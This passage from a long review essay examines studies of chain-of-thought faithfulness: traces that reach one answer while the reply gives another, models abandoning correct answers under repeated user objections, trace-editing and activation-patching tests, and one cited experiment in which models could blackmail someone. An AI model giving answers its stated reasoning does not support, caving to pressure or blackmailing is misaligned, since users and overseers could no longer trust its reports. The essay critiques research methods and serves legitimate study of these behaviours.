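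This is decent evidence that the direction affects how readily a model corrects errors. It doesn't show that the model detected the mistake while writing the trace, because the activations come from the reply, where the model may already be writing out the corrected sum. Phan and colleagues checked that a classifier could separate successful corrections from failed ones when both followed a planted mistake. But the two groups of replies also contain different working, and the classifier may have relied on that difference. Their original classifier also labeled about two-thirds of the failed corrections as successful, so it was probably responding in part to the planted text.

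### When a user keeps objecting

Pressure from a user can produce the same kind of mismatch as in the capacitor response. In each conversation in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the model answers a question, and the user then objects eight times without offering new evidence. The objections come in random order and range from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to expertise. Two suggest a specific wrong answer.

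For questions that a model first answered correctly, the researchers found the first round in which it switched to a wrong answer. They used Qwen3-32B as a judge to identify which option the trace from that round supported, without giving it the question or the answer key. If the trace still supported the right option, they called the response an "unfaithful capitulation".

In one example, Qwen3-32B answers a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the follow-up "Are you sure?", it works through the options again in its trace and concludes, "The answer is C," but gives D in its reply.

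The main results are also for Qwen3-32B, which can run with its thinking trace on or off. MT-Consistency contains general knowledge questions with four options. The last column multiplies the two percentages before it, which gives the rough share of all questions on which the first switch was a mismatch:

| Questions | Thinking | Switched to a wrong answer (%) | Trace still right at the switch (%) | Mismatch as a share of questions (%) |
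|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0 | 50.7 | 6.1 |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1 | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5 | 50.0 | 8.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3 | 32.0 | 1.4 |

The shares are approximate because the paper doesn't say which questions the switching rates cover. Each set has 700 questions. But on MT-Consistency, 67 switches at a rate of 12.0% with thinking on imply a total of about 558, and the 179 switches with thinking off imply about 595. These totals could be the numbers of questions the model first got right. But the implied totals for MMLU-Pro are only about 229 and 221, and it is hard to believe that Qwen3-32B got just a third of the questions right. If the true total were 700, the MMLU-Pro shares would fall to 2.9% and 1.7%.

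Among switches, a correct trace was about four times as common with thinking on as with it off for MT-Consistency, and more than three times as common for MMLU-Pro. As a share of all questions, these mismatches were only about 1.6 times as common with thinking on for both. There were roughly 34 mismatches with thinking on and 23 with it off for MT-Consistency, and 20 and 12 for MMLU-Pro. If the samples are treated as independent, neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though both counts are higher with thinking on.

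Most of the contrast comes from the other switches, in which the trace was also wrong or reached no clear conclusion. Turning thinking on reduced these from about 26% to 6% of the MT-Consistency questions and from about 32% to 9% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Thinking mainly kept the model from abandoning its reasoning under pressure. Mismatches then made up half of the switches because few of the other kind were left.

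The results suggest that thinking may moderately increase this kind of mismatch between trace and answer while making wrong answers much less common. The paper goes further and presents the comparison as causal evidence that reasoning creates the gap. Using the same model and questions in both conditions is a strength, but the headline percentages cover only the questions on which the model switched, and those questions differ with thinking on and off.

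The other models provide little further evidence. GPT-OSS-20B also writes a separate trace, and that trace was right in 9 of its 17 switches on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B wrote its reasoning in the reply, and that reasoning was right in 2 of 9 switches. This fits the paper's idea that a separate trace makes mismatches more likely, but the samples are tiny and the models differ in many other ways.

For these main results, the model that wrote the traces also judged them, so the researchers checked its labels with GPT-4o. The labels seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o read 100 of the mismatched traces and chose the same option as the original judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and disagreed in one. However, both judges saw the same text, which was limited to 6,000 characters per trace. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, both could have missed a late change in its conclusion.

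### Where did the answer change?

In a test on Qwen3-32B, the researchers added a short answer prefix right after the model's trace and read the probability of each option letter. The right letter was still the most likely in about 84% of the mismatches, and its average probability was 0.82. The paper concludes that something between these probabilities and the written letter overrides the right answer.

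That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. At the exact point where the model writes the letter, nothing comes between its probabilities and the letter except the draw itself. Two explanations remain:

- **The reply changed the probabilities.** The model may have written something after the trace that made the wrong letter more likely. The test would miss this if its prefix differed from the text the model actually wrote.
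- **The model drew an unlikely letter.** A probability of 0.82 for the right letter leaves 0.18 for the others. Even when the trace and answer were both right, the wrong letters had an average of 0.04 between them. If the model sampled its answers at random from such probabilities, it would sometimes pick a wrong letter, and the study would record a mismatch.

Repeating the last step many times from the same trace would help separate these explanations. Always taking the most likely token would also help, because a wrong letter that still appeared couldn't be due to random sampling.

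The 84% figure also covers only 80 mismatches, and the way the researchers chose them makes a high figure likely. Each trace had already reached the right letter, so a model that has to answer immediately will tend to repeat it. In the 197 reverse cases, where the trace supported a wrong letter but the model answered correctly, the right letter was the most likely after the trace only 1.5% of the time. In both groups, the probabilities after the trace favor the trace's letter over the recorded answer.

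The paper's explanation is that the model attends to a wrong letter suggested by the user and so chooses an answer its trace doesn't support. That could explain some of the switches to wrong answers, but not the reverse cases, where the model gives the right answer after a trace that supported a wrong one. The experiment does show that most of the mismatched traces had left the right answer readily available. The change came after the trace, either in the reply or in the random sampling of the answer.

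### A repair that lowered accuracy

The researchers tried making the model answer again in line with its trace whenever the judge's reading of the trace differed from the final answer. This is an obvious fix for cases where the trace is right and the answer is wrong.

On MT-Consistency, the repair changed 13% of the answers it was applied to from wrong to right and 56% from right to wrong, lowering overall accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The repair made almost no difference on GSM8K.

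The paper's explanation is that a trace written under pressure mentions both the right option and the one the user suggested, so the new answer sometimes picks up the wrong one. This may be part of the reason, but the repair is applied without the answer key, so it also affects cases where the trace is wrong and the answer is right. In those cases, even following the trace perfectly would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Such cases may well have been common, since the test of letter probabilities included 197 of them and only 80 with a right trace and a wrong answer.

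To find out, the researchers would need to report the repair's results separately for right and wrong traces. For now, the failure is a reason not to assume that the derivation is right whenever it disagrees with the answer. In the capacitor example, a reader can check that 0.9 J is correct before changing A to C, but an automatic repair would have to solve the problem again to check this.

### Numbers, letters and short answers

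Under the last-step view, mismatches should be more common on lettered questions than on numerical ones. The pushback results seem at first to fit this. With thinking on, the trace was still right in about half of the switches on lettered questions, compared with 32% on GSM8K, where answers are numerical. The paper argues that a numerical answer is itself the last step of the calculation, so the derivation and the answer have less opportunity to disagree.

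But the GSM8K figure is based on only 25 switches, eight of them mismatches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%. GSM8K's problems also differ in subject and difficulty from those in the other sets, so the answer format may not explain the lower rate.

A better comparison uses the same questions in two formats. The researchers removed the options from the MT-Consistency questions and asked Qwen3-32B for short written answers. It switched to a wrong answer on 25.4% of the questions, and the trace was still right in 55.1% of those switches. The trace was therefore right and the answer wrong on about 14% of all questions, more than double the 6.1% with options. The totals behind these percentages are again uncertain, but the result is clear evidence that the mismatch can occur without lettered options, so confusing one label with another can't be its main cause.

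A model may also guess a number when a task is too hard. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items in a long sequence. Half of the models they measured stopped counting reliably at about 50 items or fewer, and turning reasoning on did not improve the typical result. Wrong answers that were off by more than ten tended to be round numbers, whatever the true count, and Dai and Fan call these guesses. A guess isn't necessarily a mismatch, because the trace can end in the same guess or reach no total.

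Dai and Fan also tested whether the errors came from writing out the final number. Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too low, and it kept doing so when they asked for the answer in words or as separate digits. So writing out the number did not cause the error, though the model may have made it earlier in its reasoning.

Options can still add errors of their own, as they did for the older models that wouldn't choose "Something else". The evidence isn't enough to calculate a general ratio between mismatch rates for letters and numbers, because no one has compared the formats on the same technical problems without pressure or planted mistakes.

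### What would settle the rate for current models

A useful study would give current frontier models the same physics and engineering problems in three forms. The first would ask for a value, the second would offer options that include exactly that value, and the third would give the matching option in a different unit or rounding. For the capacitor question, the matching option could be 0.9 J in the second form and 900 mJ in the third. An increase in mismatches between derivation and answer from the first form to the second would measure errors in selecting a letter, and a further increase in the third would measure errors in conversion.

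For every response, the researchers would need to record the trace's conclusion, any separate conclusion in the reply, and the final answer. They should compare these directly instead of sorting responses by correctness. People would then need to read every apparent mismatch, and a sample of the other responses to estimate how many mismatches the automatic check missed.

The study would have to be large. If the true rate is 0.5%, measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 independent responses. One run through the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would produce about one mismatch. Repeating the questions would help, but responses to the same question tend to share errors, so the study would also need many different questions.

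Outside researchers can already run this study on open-weight models because they can read the full traces. For closed models, the companies would have to run it or give others access to the raw traces. Santano had to exclude GPT-5.4 because its transcripts contained no reasoning, and even the right settings would have produced only a summary of the reasoning.

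## Whether changing the derivation changes the answer

Even an exact mismatch rate wouldn't show whether the derivation determines the answer when the two match. A model could derive 0.9 J for the capacitor and choose C, the matching option, without using the derivation to choose it. Researchers test for this by changing the derivation and checking whether the answer changes. If someone replaces 0.9 J with 1.8 J in the text and the model then answers B, the text must have affected the answer.

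The loosest of these tests count any change in the answer as a sign that the derivation influenced it. Stricter tests require the answer to change to a specific option that the researchers worked out in advance. The strictest leave the text unchanged and replace the model's activations.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Four of the simpler tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham and colleagues altered chains of thought that a model had written, then asked for the final answer again. They illustrate the tests with the problem of calculating 5!. The unaltered chain multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and reaches 120.

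| Test | What replaces the original chain | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first line, "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" | 50 |
| Adding mistakes | The product is wrongly given as 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrasing | The same steps in other words | 120 |
| Filler tokens | Rows of dots | 100 |

These results are what one would expect from a model that uses its written derivation to choose an answer. Each test rules out a different alternative. If the answer is already fixed after the first line, the later steps did not change it. If a planted mistake changes the answer, the model isn't ignoring the text. Paraphrasing would lower accuracy if the exact wording carried a hidden message, and filler dots would raise it if the model only needed more time to compute.

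The main experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, and dots didn't improve it. The other two tests gave very different results from one subject to another. In this table, a score of 0 would mean that the answer stayed the same wherever the researchers cut the chain or planted the mistake:

| Questions | Score, early answering | Score, adding mistakes | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) |
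|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the school science questions, so no single figure describes how much a model uses its reasoning. The algebra result is encouraging for technical calculations, which resemble those problems most. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its text when it can't do the task otherwise. The logic questions are an exception, because the chain often changed the answer there but hardly improved accuracy.

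An example from Lanham and colleagues shows the weakness of counting any changed answer as evidence that the model used its reasoning. In a fictional population, 30% of people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The original derivation multiplies these to get 7.2%, which is option D. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose C, 4.67%. They describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is nearer. The edit changed the answer, but the new answer doesn't follow from the new derivation.

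### Moving the letters and rewriting the conclusion

A better test for multiple-choice questions would say in advance which letter the model should give. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, did this by inserting a false list of options into the thinking trace, with every letter moved by one place. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 88 questions on global facts from MMLU. For the capacitor, the edit would look like this:

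| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the question | 0.9 mJ | 1.8 J | 0.9 J | 3 mJ |
| Options restated in the trace | 1.8 J | 0.9 J | 3 mJ | 0.9 mJ |

The model then continued the trace. It passed if it either adopted the new list and changed its conclusion from C to B, or openly rejected the list and stayed with C. On GPQA, R1-32B passed 46.38% of the time when the list appeared as an ordinary forward step, and 62.85% when it appeared as a revision of earlier reasoning. QwQ-32B, another open-weight reasoning model, passed 40.35% and 68.84% of the time, respectively.

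Xiong and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to revisions than to forward steps, but the wording could also explain the difference. The forward step began with "Let me check the options again", while the revision included the statement that "a reliable external correction has just come in" and that the original labels were wrong. A model might follow the revision because it appears to come from an outside authority.

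Failures are also hard to interpret. In one failed case, QwQ had been reasoning toward B, 19%, when the inserted list moved 19% to C. The model didn't mention the change and answered "B) 19%". The scoring rules count this as unfaithful because the model neither followed the new list nor objected to it. But the original question, with the correct list, was still in the prompt. The model kept the value it had settled on and used the letter from the original list, which is what a careful reader would want.

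In a separate experiment, Xiong and colleagues left the trace alone until its end and then changed the conclusion to a wrong option. Sometimes they added only a bare statement that the wrong option was the most appropriate. Sometimes GPT-4o mini wrote a plausible argument for it. They measured two things:

- **Draft reliance** is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer whether it writes a normal reply or has to answer immediately after the trace.
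- **Draft-answer consistency** is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the altered conclusion.

| Model | GPQA, reliance (%) | GPQA, consistency (%) | MMLU, reliance (%) | MMLU, consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 48.65 | 39.67 | 80.27 | 78.34 |
| R1-14B | 71.21 | 46.37 | 93.10 | 64.59 |
| R1-32B | 67.08 | 40.82 | 94.54 | 81.75 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.83 | 19.54 | 85.62 | 13.39 |

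The reliance figures show that the reply often does more than summarize the trace. On about a third of the GPQA cases, R1-32B changed its answer when it could reason again in its reply. In one case with QwQ, the altered trace for a survey question about Tunisia ended in B, 39%. The model answered B when forced to answer at once, but when allowed a normal reply, it wrote that 39% was inconsistent with the data and answered A.

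The name "reliance" is misleading, because a model that ignored its trace and solved every question from the prompt would give the same answer both times and score 100%. QwQ may partly do this, since its reliance score on GPQA is the highest and its consistency is by far the lowest.

Low consistency isn't clearly a fault either. Suppose the capacitor trace derives 0.9 J and the researchers add, without giving a reason, that the answer is A. A model that answers C fails the test, even though its derivation supports C. In GPQA cases with a normal reply, R1-32B gave the inserted option 17.41% of the time after a bare statement like this and 42.81% of the time after a plausible argument. One would expect this difference if the model weighs the argument instead of simply copying the last letter it read.

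### Requiring the whole response to hang together

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tried to deal with this by combining two conditions. They collected 7,186 problems in seven subjects and had OpenAI's o3 write a flawed piece of reasoning for each one, leading to a specific wrong answer. They put this text at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. A model passes a problem if it meets both conditions:

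- **Stance consistency.** The reasoning, any explanation in the reply, and the final answer all support the same conclusion, or the model says explicitly what was wrong with the earlier part. This has to hold both with and without the inserted text.
- **Causal influence.** The inserted text changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, its final answer, or both.

They scored only problems where the flawed text disagreed with the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would mean nothing.

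Across twelve open-weight models, 50.27% of the scored cases passed. The pass rate was 70.17% for legal questions, 28.06% for mathematics and 24.18% for code. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate, at 47.87%, and Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 6.98%.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that written reasoning is least trustworthy in exactly the subjects where people most want to check it. But consider three possible responses to an inserted capacitor derivation that forgets the ½ and reaches 1.8 J, from a model that had originally answered C:

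| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1.8 J and answers B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts 1.8 J in its trace, then answers C without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Points out the missing ½, derives 0.9 J and answers C | Yes | No | No |

The third response, in which the model catches the mistake and returns to its original answer, is the best one, but it fails by this definition because the inserted text did not change the answer.

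This flaw in the definition probably doesn't explain most of the low scores. Han and colleagues found that failures came mainly from inconsistency after the insertion, and less from a lack of influence. They attribute the results in mathematics and code to silent corrections, where the model abandons the error without saying so. In the Qwen and R1 models, the inconsistency often appeared late, between the trace and the reply. This resembles the recovery from planted arithmetic errors that Phan and colleagues observed. In the gpt-oss models, it appeared early, where the model's own reasoning took over from the inserted text.

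So the 28.06% is evidence that models often fail to explain their corrections, but much weaker evidence that their own derivations don't matter, since a model has to do some working to get from a flawed derivation to the right answer. Inconsistency was comparatively rare when no text was inserted, which agrees with the low mismatch rates on ordinary problems.

### Edits with one right outcome

In some tasks, the final answer follows mechanically from the intermediate work. In one chemistry task, the model marks items on a grading rubric as true or false, and the score is the sum of the points for the true items. If an item is flipped, the correct new score is therefore known. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four such tasks, with thinking traces off. It compared how often a model's decision matched its own intermediate work with how often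 it matched an edited version.

Their main measure is the share of cases in which the decision matches the model's own work, minus the share in which it also matches the edited version. This gap averages roughly 18 to 24 percentage points on three of the four tasks, and they conclude that models often fail to update. But requiring two successes instead of one tends to produce a gap even when a model follows the edits as well as its own work. Qwen3 32B matched its own rubric 85% of the time and the edited rubric 86% of the time, but it matched both only 75% of the time, which gives a gap of 10 points.

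The results of the direct comparison are more mixed. Averaged over the twelve models, the score matched the model's own rubric 63% of the time and the edited one 58% of the time. On a task of predicting the output of a short computer program, the figures were 46% and 30%. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, went from 74% to 17%.

The two tasks differ in what the model can do without its intermediate work. A student's chemistry score depends on the rubric and its weights, but a strong model can work out a program's output again from the code if its trace contains a wrong value. Most physics questions are more like the program task, because they contain everything needed to solve them.

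Somov and colleagues then let the models pass their intermediate work to a tool that computed the decision. In most cases this reduced the gap to less than 3 points. They mostly take this to mean that the models had trouble carrying out the last step, which would support the last-step view. But for the programming task they conclude that the models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool prevented this.

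The tool can't show whether the model slipped or preferred A all along, because it would fix both problems. If the model has to copy "0.9 J" into a program that finds the matching option, it will get C in either case. The result is more useful as practical advice, that it is safer to let a program do the last step when that step is mechanical.

### Replacing activations instead of words

Every edit to the text has the same problem, which is that the model can see it. A planted error may look odd, and the model may respond to the oddness. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this with activation patching, the method that Wiegreffe and colleagues used to find where a model picks its letter. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to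 follow them from a starting name, writing down the name it reaches at each step. The procedure was:

1. Let the model solve the problem and write out its steps.
2. Change one fact in the prompt so that one step leads to a different name, run the model again, and save its activations at the tokens where it states that name.
3. Go back to the original run and insert the saved activations at the same stated step, in one layer.
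4. Let the model continue, and count a success only if it gives the final answer that the different name leads to.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with patches in layer 8 of 36:

| Change | Answer moved to the predicted name (%) |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2 |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patch the stated step | 76.9 |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3 |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0 |

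This is the best evidence in this group that the content of a stated step can affect the answer. About three-quarters of the patches led to one specific name, whereas a patch that only disrupted the model would produce random errors. The random-position control makes it unlikely that the saved activations would have had the same effect wherever they were inserted in the text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, by 11.4 points on matched items, but this is less certain. A patch in layer 8 leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where the model can still use it, and they had to shorten some patches because the two names had different lengths. Patching the fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit for patching, moved only 83% of the answers. Patching the stated steps moved 76.9%, about 93% of that limit, so much of the difference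 from text editing could be due to incomplete patches.

Model size made a large difference. In Qwen3-1.7B, patching worked 54.8% of the time overall, but the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. In Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% for every number of lookups. Two small models from one family can't establish a trend, and the task has no arithmetic or answer options. Because the names are invented, the model also can't have memorized the answer in training, as it might have for the capacitor question.

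*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes the activations from a single token of a chain of thought and inserts them into a run where the model has to answer without reasoning. These activations can produce the right answer even when the original chain ended in a wrong one, so the paper includes such chains. For a response that derives 0.9 J and answers A, this method could show that the information needed for C was present during the derivation, but not that the original run used it.

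Finding the same internal features in a direct answer and a reasoned one doesn't show how much the answer depends on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features, on five models and four sets of questions, including GSM8K. They compared the features active just before a direct answer with those active just before an answer that followed a chain of thought. Removing the shared features from the direct run clearly lowered the probability of its answer, while removing random other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. A high overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than it would have been anyway.

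Their test provides little evidence about mismatches because they kept only cases where the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed. Both runs are then about to produce the same answer, so the features they share may mostly represent that answer. If so, those features would strongly affect the answer even if the derivation had contributed nothing.

### Which part of the derivation matters

A mismatch appears at the end of a response, so it would help to know whether the end of the derivation has less influence than the middle. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that it does. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. If m is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer's first token to the best alternative, then

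loss = 100 × (m with the original chain − m with the corrupted chain) / |m with the original chain|

A loss of 100 means that the preference has disappeared, and a negative loss means that the corruption made the model more confident of the right answer. On GSM8K, the average loss was 96.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models depended heavily on the text for arithmetic. On a set of logic puzzles, Gemma's loss was −52.5, although it got 99% of them right. It apparently had another way to reach the answer, which the written steps interfered with.

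Ye and colleagues say that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their results vary more than this. On GSM8K the peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8, and on a bracket-matching task at step 9 or 11 of 12. On the logic puzzles it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, so they had no later steps where influence could decline.

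The procedure itself could also produce a decline. When the researchers corrupt a late step, all the earlier steps remain in place and correct. If a capacitor derivation has already reached ½ × (20 × 10⁻⁶) × 90,000, a wrong value in the next line may have little effect, because the model can finish the multiplication without it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss could mean that the model doesn't use the step or that the steps before it were enough. They suggest replacing the corrupted step without removing the rest.

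The kind of step may matter more than its position. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured the influence of single sentences by having a model rewrite its reasoning from that point many times. In R1-8B, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. A plausible reason is that a model can redo a calculation but tends to stick with a plan. Deciding to use ½CV² probably matters more to the final answer than writing that 300² is 90,000. Editing a single number is therefore a fairly weak test of whether the derivation as a whole affects the answer.

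### What an unchanged answer can mean

Researchers often treat an unchanged answer as proof that a step did nothing. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) alters one step at a time on GPQA and other tests. It counts the step as faithful if the answer changes, and otherwise concludes that the model did not take the step into account. An unchanged answer has at least three other possible explanations.

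The model may have corrected the error, as R1-32B may have done in the ducks problem. The rest of the derivation may have been enough to reach the answer without the altered step. Or the model may have written the same content again later.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from chains of thought. The content of a removed sentence often reappeared later in the chain, so they kept resampling until it no longer did. They also found that an edit's effect depends on its source. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had effects close to zero. Sentences with the desired meaning, picked from many continuations generated by the model itself, had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely.

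A handwritten edit can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is, because the model may ignore text it would never have written. This comparison covers decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing, where many considerations could change the outcome. But in a calculation, the model can check an inserted line of arithmetic against the question, so even a natural-sounding error may have little effect.

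### What a changed answer can mean

When editing the derivation changes the answer, the model has used the finished derivation it was given, but it may not have needed the derivation in its original response. For example, a model that reads an edited derivation ending in 1.8 J and answers B may only have matched the last value to an option.

In the original response, the question and the derivation both lead to 0.9 J, so the model could have used either. The edit makes them conflict, so the result shows which one the model follows in that case. A model that can answer the capacitor question correctly without a derivation could still follow an edited one.

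Like Zaman and Srivastava, Macar and colleagues removed a hint but kept the text the model had written after seeing it. They took 40 MMLU questions on which R1-14B was more likely to choose a wrong option when a hint said that a professor favored it. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, first with one sentence of that chain, then with two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

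This supports Zaman and Srivastava's finding that the text itself can influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that the hint shaped the text in a special way, because any chain that ends in B will tend to support B. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably produce a similar rise. Comparing the two would show how much the hint added.

The choice of responses affects these results too. Ye and colleagues tested only problems that the models had answered correctly, which is common practice. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what this does to a score. For each problem, let C be 1 if the model gets the original right and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if it gives the new right answer after a change to an intermediate value. Then the average of A among correctly answered problems is E[AC]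 / E[C], and it differs from the overall average by

E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The filter raises the score if models that get the original problem right also tend to handle the change well. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, it raised GLM-5.3's score from 50.7% to 58.1%. Pan and Pan presented the changed version as a separate problem instead of editing a trace, so their score partly measures whether the model can solve the new problem. The formula also applies to edited traces. For research on mismatches, the filter causes a bigger problem than a higher score, because it removes every response with a right derivation and a wrong answer.

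### An experiment that could decide between the views

A test of the capacitor response needs a change that gives the model nothing to repair. One way is to keep part of the data out of the question. Suppose the question gives the voltage, 300 V, and a part number, and the model has to look up the capacitance. The lookup returns 20 microfarads, and the model derives 0.9 J. The researchers then change the result of the lookup in the trace to 40 microfarads and adjust the derivation to match:

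½ × (40 × 10⁻⁶ F) × (300 V)² = 1.8 J

The derivation now follows correctly from the data the model has, and its result is option B. The model can't recover 0.9 J by rereading the question, because the question never gave the capacitance. If it still answers C, it isn't using the derivation.

The more informative step would be to apply the same change to natural mismatches, where a model has derived 0.9 J and answered A, 0.9 mJ, without any hint or planted error. The researchers would stop each response just before the point where its answer departs from the derivation, make one change, and sample the rest many times. The views predict different results:

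| Change | A chance slip | A consistent unit error | A fixed preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only sample again | Mostly C | Mostly A | Mostly A |
| Lookup and derivation changed to give 1.8 J | Mostly B | Mostly B | Mostly A |
| 0.9 mJ and 3 mJ trade places in the question | Mostly C | Mostly D | Mostly A |

A model that matches the digits and overlooks the unit would keep choosing 0.9 mJ when the options move, but it would choose 1.8 J correctly when the derivation gives that answer, since only one option contains those digits. A model that prefers the first option would choose A every time. A model that had learned in training that the answer is 0.9 mJ would also keep choosing it when the options move, but would probably stay with it when the derivation changes. Sampling again also shows whether a wrong letter was just an unlucky draw, which *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*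 left open.

The researchers should sample replies of normal length as well as immediate answers, because Xiong and colleagues found that the two often differ. On open-weight models, they could also patch the activations at "0.9 J" with those from a run that reached 1.8 J, using the same controls as in the lookup task. Wong and colleagues found that small models choose an option before they attach its letter, so patching the value and the letter separately might show whether a model chose the wrong option or attached the wrong letter to the option it chose.

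If natural mismatches occur in 0.5% of responses, collecting 100 of them takes about 20,000 responses. Closed models would be especially hard to test because, as Han and colleagues note, they often have safeguards against editing their traces. When Han and colleagues put the inserted reasoning into an ordinary conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as something the user had said. A test of the derivation done this way becomes another test of user pressure.

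## When the model settles on its answer

Editing a derivation can show that a model uses the text it is given, but not whether the model already had an answer before it wrote its own derivation. In the capacitor response, the model may have favored A, 0.9 mJ, as soon as it read the options, or it may have had no preference until it wrote 0.9 J. To find out, researchers try to read an answer from the model at earlier points in the response.

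### Reading an answer early

The simplest way to test when a model settles on its answer is forced answering, as in the early-answering test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. Researchers cut the trace short and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then has to answer even if it hasn't decided yet. It can also work out an easy answer after the phrase is added, so a forced answer of C doesn't prove that it had already chosen C.

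A probe trained to predict the eventual answer doesn't interrupt the response, but it can succeed by using anything that correlates with the answer. If a model usually gets a certain kind of question right, activations that represent the relevant facts will predict its answer, even if the model hasn't yet drawn the conclusion.

The third method is the logit lens. A language model converts the activations of its last layer into token probabilities, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. A high probability for "A" might mean that the model has chosen option A, but it could also reflect a general bias toward the first letter.

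A model that can answer correctly without reasoning may still answer wrongly when it is forced to answer partway through a written solution. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. On 100 addition problems with two- or four-digit numbers, two versions got 98% and 99% right without any reasoning. When Dalton gave them the first two-thirds of a written solution and forced an answer, they got 17% to 22% right, compared with 89% to 96% when they had the complete solution.

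The models must still be able to add partway through a solution, but Dalton suggests that an unfinished solution may lead them to write an intermediate result, such as the digit for one column, instead of the total. He therefore distinguishes an answer the model can give when asked from a settled answer, which stays correct at every later point, and he reports that answers in his traces settled late.

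At the end of the prompt, Dalton's probes predicted the digits of the sum no better than always guessing the most common digit, even though the models could write the whole sum immediately. A probe can therefore miss an answer that the model can give. The probes predicted carries better, with about 72% accuracy compared with 55% to 57% from guessing, but pushing the activations along the carry probe's direction didn't change the answer in the way a different carry would.

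### Predicting and steering the answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that probes could often predict an answer before the reasoning began. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. They took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and computed

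w = average for responses that ended in yes − average for responses that ended in no

The probe scores a new response by how closely its activations point in the direction w. They randomized which letter stood for yes, so the probe had to predict the content of the answer. The table shows its AUROC (0.5 is chance) next to the average gain in accuracy from letting the models reason:

| Questions | AUROC before reasoning, range across models | Average gain from reasoning (points) |
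|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 |

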